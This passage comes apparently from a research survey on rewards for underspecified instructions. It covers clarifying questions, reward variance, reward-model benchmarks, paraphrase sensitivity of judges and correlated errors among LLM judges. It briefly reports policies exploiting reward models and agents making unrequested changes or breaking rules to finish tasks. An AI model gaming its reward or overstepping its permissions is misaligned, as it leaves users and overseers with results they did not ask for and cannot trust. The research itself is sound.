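where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is how often the same model and harness succeeded at that task with the full instruction. The estimate assumes that one request would have brought back all the missing information, which is optimistic.

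For tasks with a missing goal, estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. For tasks with missing constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked. Agents notice a missing goal because it often stops their work, but they can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

NullClaw's observed success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of Codex, another harness, but these estimates put it 6.4 points higher. Tests that leave questions unanswered penalise agents for asking them. The best harness depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the observed success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points but lowered that of GPT-5.6-Sol by 8.1.

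### Whether people ask better questions

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separated finding out what the user wants from carrying it out. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant. Here, it can't see which task the user intends.) A simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the task was to buy a toy excavator. The model ranked 15 candidate tasks after each turn, and the researchers checked whether the intended task was ranked first when the model decided to start work.

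On such abstract requests, 14 models identified the right task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. All the models scored between 81% and 88% on the original, fully specified shopping tasks, so failing to understand the products was not their main problem.

The researchers also tested 50 people in the assistant's role, who identified the right product 48% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 22–32% because the people received more concrete requests, for only five products. On the same requests, the best model scored 36.9% and a typical one about 25%. The standard errors were 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for the best model, so people's lead over that model could be due to chance, though their lead over a typical model is clearer. With so few products, a single one could also affect the scores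 a lot, and 13 of the 14 models never identified the travel mug.

When the models read conversations that people had conducted, their median score rose from 25% to 49.5%. They were better at drawing the right conclusion from a good conversation than at conducting one. Some decided too soon; GPT-5.4 models started work after about one or two turns. But longer conversations were not enough by themselves. Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight turns and still identified only 16% of products from abstract requests.

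### What to reward

When an instruction states every requirement of a task, an agent that follows it literally earns the full reward. An agent that searches the records for further requirements or questions the user can't earn more, and it earns less if each step is penalized. Training only on such tasks therefore never rewards an agent for inferring a missing requirement or asking about one. This could explain the large losses on TiGanEval, but Liu and colleagues did no training, so they didn't compare models that had learned from full and partial instructions. Li and colleagues similarly criticize coding benchmarks, arguing that they encourage models to guess what users mean.

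Training on incomplete requests can change this, as the methods that reward good questions have shown. Dai and colleagues score each conversation as

R = 1.5 · (1 − (rank − 1) / 14) − 0.02 · turns

where *rank* is the position of the right task among the 15 candidates when the agent commits. An agent that commits after one turn with the right task in eighth place scores 0.73. If it takes six turns and ranks the right task first, it scores 1.38, so the extra questions are worthwhile. Reinforcement learning with a reward of this form raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on abstract shopping requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations that ended in a confident wrong answer fell from 53.0% to 18.8%. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of task.

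That reward teaches an agent to get missing information from the user, because the simulated user is the only source. Rewarding investigation requires tasks where the evidence is in the project, as in TiGanEval. Liu and colleagues' method for turning fully specified tasks into partially specified ones could supply such tasks. The training set would also need tasks with complete instructions and tasks with gaps that the agent can safely fill itself, or the agent could learn to ask every time.

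A reward that counts only hidden requirements would still encourage unrequested changes, since any of them might happen to meet one. AM-Bench's measure of success avoids part of this problem by multiplying completion by compliance:

success = completed (0 or 1) · stayed within the rules (0 or 1)

An agent that completes its task by breaking a rule gets no reward. This protects only what the designer's rules cover, but it keeps some of the restraint that makes literal execution attractive.

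An instruction both describes a result and gives permission to act. The TiGanEval results are a strong reason to look beyond the user's words when working out what result she wants, and an agent using inverse reward design likewise doesn't take her silence as proof that she doesn't care. The AM-Bench results are a reason to be stricter about permission. In the shop, the agent can read the logs and make the new retry module check whether a payment has already gone through, because that is part of making the requested feature work. If it also finds customers whom the shop charged twice last month, it should tell the owner and ask before refunding them.

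## How to tell whether a learned reward is good

A reward for "put the red circle above the blue square" is easy to test once a designer has defined "above", because a program can then check every output of the reward. A program can't check a reward for "make this report shorter" in the same way, because a reward model that favours a one-page version is right for some users and wrong for others. Researchers compare methods using at least eight measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

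| Measurement | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out judgments | Whether the reward model ranks responses as its annotators would | Whether the annotators understood the user, and how far apart the scores are |
| Accuracy on unseen instructions | Whether the model has learned more than its training examples | Readings that are absent from the test as well |
| Stability under paraphrase | Whether irrelevant changes of wording affect the verdict | A model that ignores the instruction also passes |
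| Reversal of the verdict when the context changes | Whether the model uses the context | Whether it can find the relevant context by itself |
| Fit to the spread of human opinion | Whether the model detects disagreement | Why people disagree, and which group the user belongs to |
| Success of the trained policy as judged by people | Whether training on the reward produces what people want | Faults the judges don't notice, and whether the reward or the training caused a failure |
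| Loss against a fully specified control | How much of the failure comes from missing information | Requirements that the full instruction omits too |
| Number of questions asked | The burden on the user | Whether the answers were worth the effort |

When these measurements disagree, the trained policy's success should usually count most, provided it is judged by people who recorded beforehand what they wanted. The control helps interpret the result, because an agent that also fails with the full instruction has some other problem. Both measurements require a trained policy and often paid judges, so researchers mostly rely on cheaper ones, especially agreement with held-out judgments.

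### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Agreement is usually reported as accuracy, the share of pairs of responses that the reward model orders correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, but training depends on it. The usual algorithms make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below. If the policy's typical responses all get nearly the same score, each update changes the policy very little.

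*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the responses the policy currently writes. In an invented example, a policy writes three drafts equally often for a user who wants one page.

| | True value | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page version | 1 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
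| Trimmed version | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Unchanged report | −1 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.087 |

Suppose training can adjust the probability of each draft separately. The true value then rises at first in proportion to the average of

(true value − its mean) · (reward − its mean)

For model A this is (1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0 + (−1) × (−0.01)) / 3, or about 0.0067. For model B it is (1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.3) + (−1) × (−0.1)) / 3, or about 0.167. The policy initially improves 25 times as fast with model B, although B wrongly scores the unchanged report higher than the trimmed version.

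Multiplying A's scores by 25 would remove the difference if these were the only responses. But A may also give −1 to gibberish that the policy almost never writes. On a fixed scale, the large gap between gibberish and ordinary drafts leaves little room for differences among the ordinary drafts.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training, no matter how accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. Variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

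They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human judgment and putting all rewards on a common scale. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, with reward variances from 0.314 to 0.630. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but they had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

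The negative correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it isn't a general rule. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the less accurate rewards, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked in *RewardBench 2* whether a reward model's test score predicts its usefulness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests from real users. In most of the test, the reward model scores four responses and must score the only correct one highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

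In one study, researchers first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to questions from tests outside the benchmark. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The link was much weaker when the researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts, and in these cases even some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped.

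The two results fit the theory. Choosing among finished responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for that purpose. Training also depends on the gaps between scores and on the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore call a good benchmark score necessary but insufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

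Policies can learn to exploit a reward model even when its training labels are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find mistakes in mathematical solutions without human labels. The model was about as good as several supervised models at picking the best of eight solutions. In reinforcement learning, policies quickly learned to exploit a model trained on correct labels, while the unsupervised model failed less often and less severely.

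*RewardBench 2* includes a test that suits underspecified instructions better than ordinary accuracy does. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The same test would work for the L-like shape of red blocks, but somebody would first have to decide which answers are acceptable. That decision is harder for the breakfast picture.

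### The same request in other words

A reward that changes when a user rephrases the same request is partly a reward for phrasing. The most careful recent test of this is *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which covers 25 language models used as judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge received an item twice with the same instructions and again with reworded instructions. The measure is

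cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording

The subtraction matters because some judges give different answers when asked the identical question again. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same but only 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a difference of 20.6 percentage points.

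Rewording caused an average loss across judges of 18.1 points on these ratings, 5.7 on factual correctness, 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss above their two-point threshold only for the ratings and factual correctness. Much of the instability in the ratings was movement between neighbouring scores. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. This is a reason for caution about rewards on a 1-to-5 or 1-to-10 scale, which robot reward models and some rubric verifiers use.

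*JudgeSense* rewords only the judge's instructions, whereas *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) rewords the user's request. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses in different styles, four requests that each call for one of the styles, and three wordings of every request. The reward model with the best pairwise accuracy (70.0%) ranked all four responses in the same order across the three wordings in 58.0% of cases. A much larger language model that wrote out a full ranking was almost as accurate (69.8%) but kept the same order in only 16.3% of cases. The test doesn't correct for how often a model changes its ranking when the wording stays the same, so wording may not explain all of that difference.

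A learned reward should sometimes change when an instruction is reworded. A traveller who says "the JetBlue flight" instead of "the expensive flight" may be revealing what she likes. A paraphrase test should therefore include only rewordings that leave the user's likely intent unchanged, and neither study asked people to confirm this for every pair. The test also doesn't measure correctness, since a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets a perfect score.

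### Whether the verdict follows the context

The opposite test changes the meaning and checks whether the verdict changes too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion for a good answer in medical conversations but left the answer unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter judge model reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that didn't, the verdict changed in 37.7% of pairs.

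The judge dates from 2024, and a stronger one would probably do better. Some of the failures may also be faults in the test, because another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. But a paraphrase test would not reveal these failures, because a judge that never changes its verdict would get a perfect score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore tests the same judge on both rewritten responses that should change the verdict and reformatted or paraphrased ones that shouldn't.

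*EVALUESTEER* is a harder test for a reward model, which has to find the relevant context in a long description of the user. It combines 18 sets of values, taken from respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as brevity and warmth, to create 288 invented users. Six reward models each received a user's profile and chose between two answers to a question such as whether family is important.

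The best models scored below 75% when given the full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, but above 99% when given only the statements relevant to the question. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant statements, which a test with a single stated criterion does not require.

The study also found biases that a user profile has to overcome. Without a profile, the reward models tended to prefer secular answers and answers that put little weight on national pride or authority. Five of the six leaned towards long, confident answers. When one answer matched the user's values and the other her preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. Cutting the profile to four statements of each kind didn't remove this bias. A test that varied only style would therefore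 make these models look far more responsive to users than they are.

### When language models write the test

Suppose a language model takes "make this report shorter" to mean one page. It writes a rubric that rewards one-page drafts, a second model ranks some drafts by that rubric, and a third model, the one being tested, agrees with every ranking. The test includes no judgments from users who wanted to keep their content. Agreement among the models may show only that they share a default reading, just as the coding model's ten programs all relied on the same assumption.

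Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

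where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions. If the three judges in the Scale AI study of rubrics made errors with the same correlation, they would be worth about 1.7 votes.

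Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also found that newer models scoring essays, dialogue and assistants' replies agreed with one another more than with the human labels, on all seven sets of graded ratings. For replies from AI assistants, for example, agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a classifier called Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors.

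The human labels also have weaknesses. In one set of chatbot dialogues, the judges agreed with the labels at 0.39, while individual raters agreed with the other raters at only 0.36. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels, or rating conventions that the models were never shown, could also produce the pattern. The models may therefore not share a misreading, but the gap still means that their agreement with each other isn't proof that they are right.

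*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using one model's judgment to justify another's is circular and that no improvement or calibration can fix this. The argument is convincing when every check is another model's opinion, but too strong when the calibration uses outside evidence. If a judge's ratings have matched people's recorded wishes on one set of requests, that is some reason to trust its ratings on similar ones.

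Several of this field's tests, including the preference-reversal data, RABench and RoboRewardBench, are partly circular because language models wrote or ranked some of their contents. In *EVALUESTEER*, GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly using the relevant facts. The score above 99% therefore largely results from this selection, although people who checked a sample judged 98.6% of it valid.

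Other designs take the verdict from programs or physical events. A program can check some requirements, such as the instruction in *RewardBench 2* to answer "without the letter u". Programs also check the hidden requirements in the tasks with matched full and partial instructions, so a double charge counts as a failure even if a model that shares the agent's default reading would accept it. For robots, physical events can serve as the reference. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares progress estimates with recordings annotated with the stages of the task and mistakes such as dropped objects and empty grasps.

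A program or an annotation still reflects the reading its author chose. For an ambiguous request, the reference has to come from people who interpret the request differently and who record what they want before they see any drafts. Neither *AdvancedIF* nor the flight experiment meets this requirement. The experts in *AdvancedIF* avoided ambiguous requests, and the customers in the flight experiment worked from assigned preferences.
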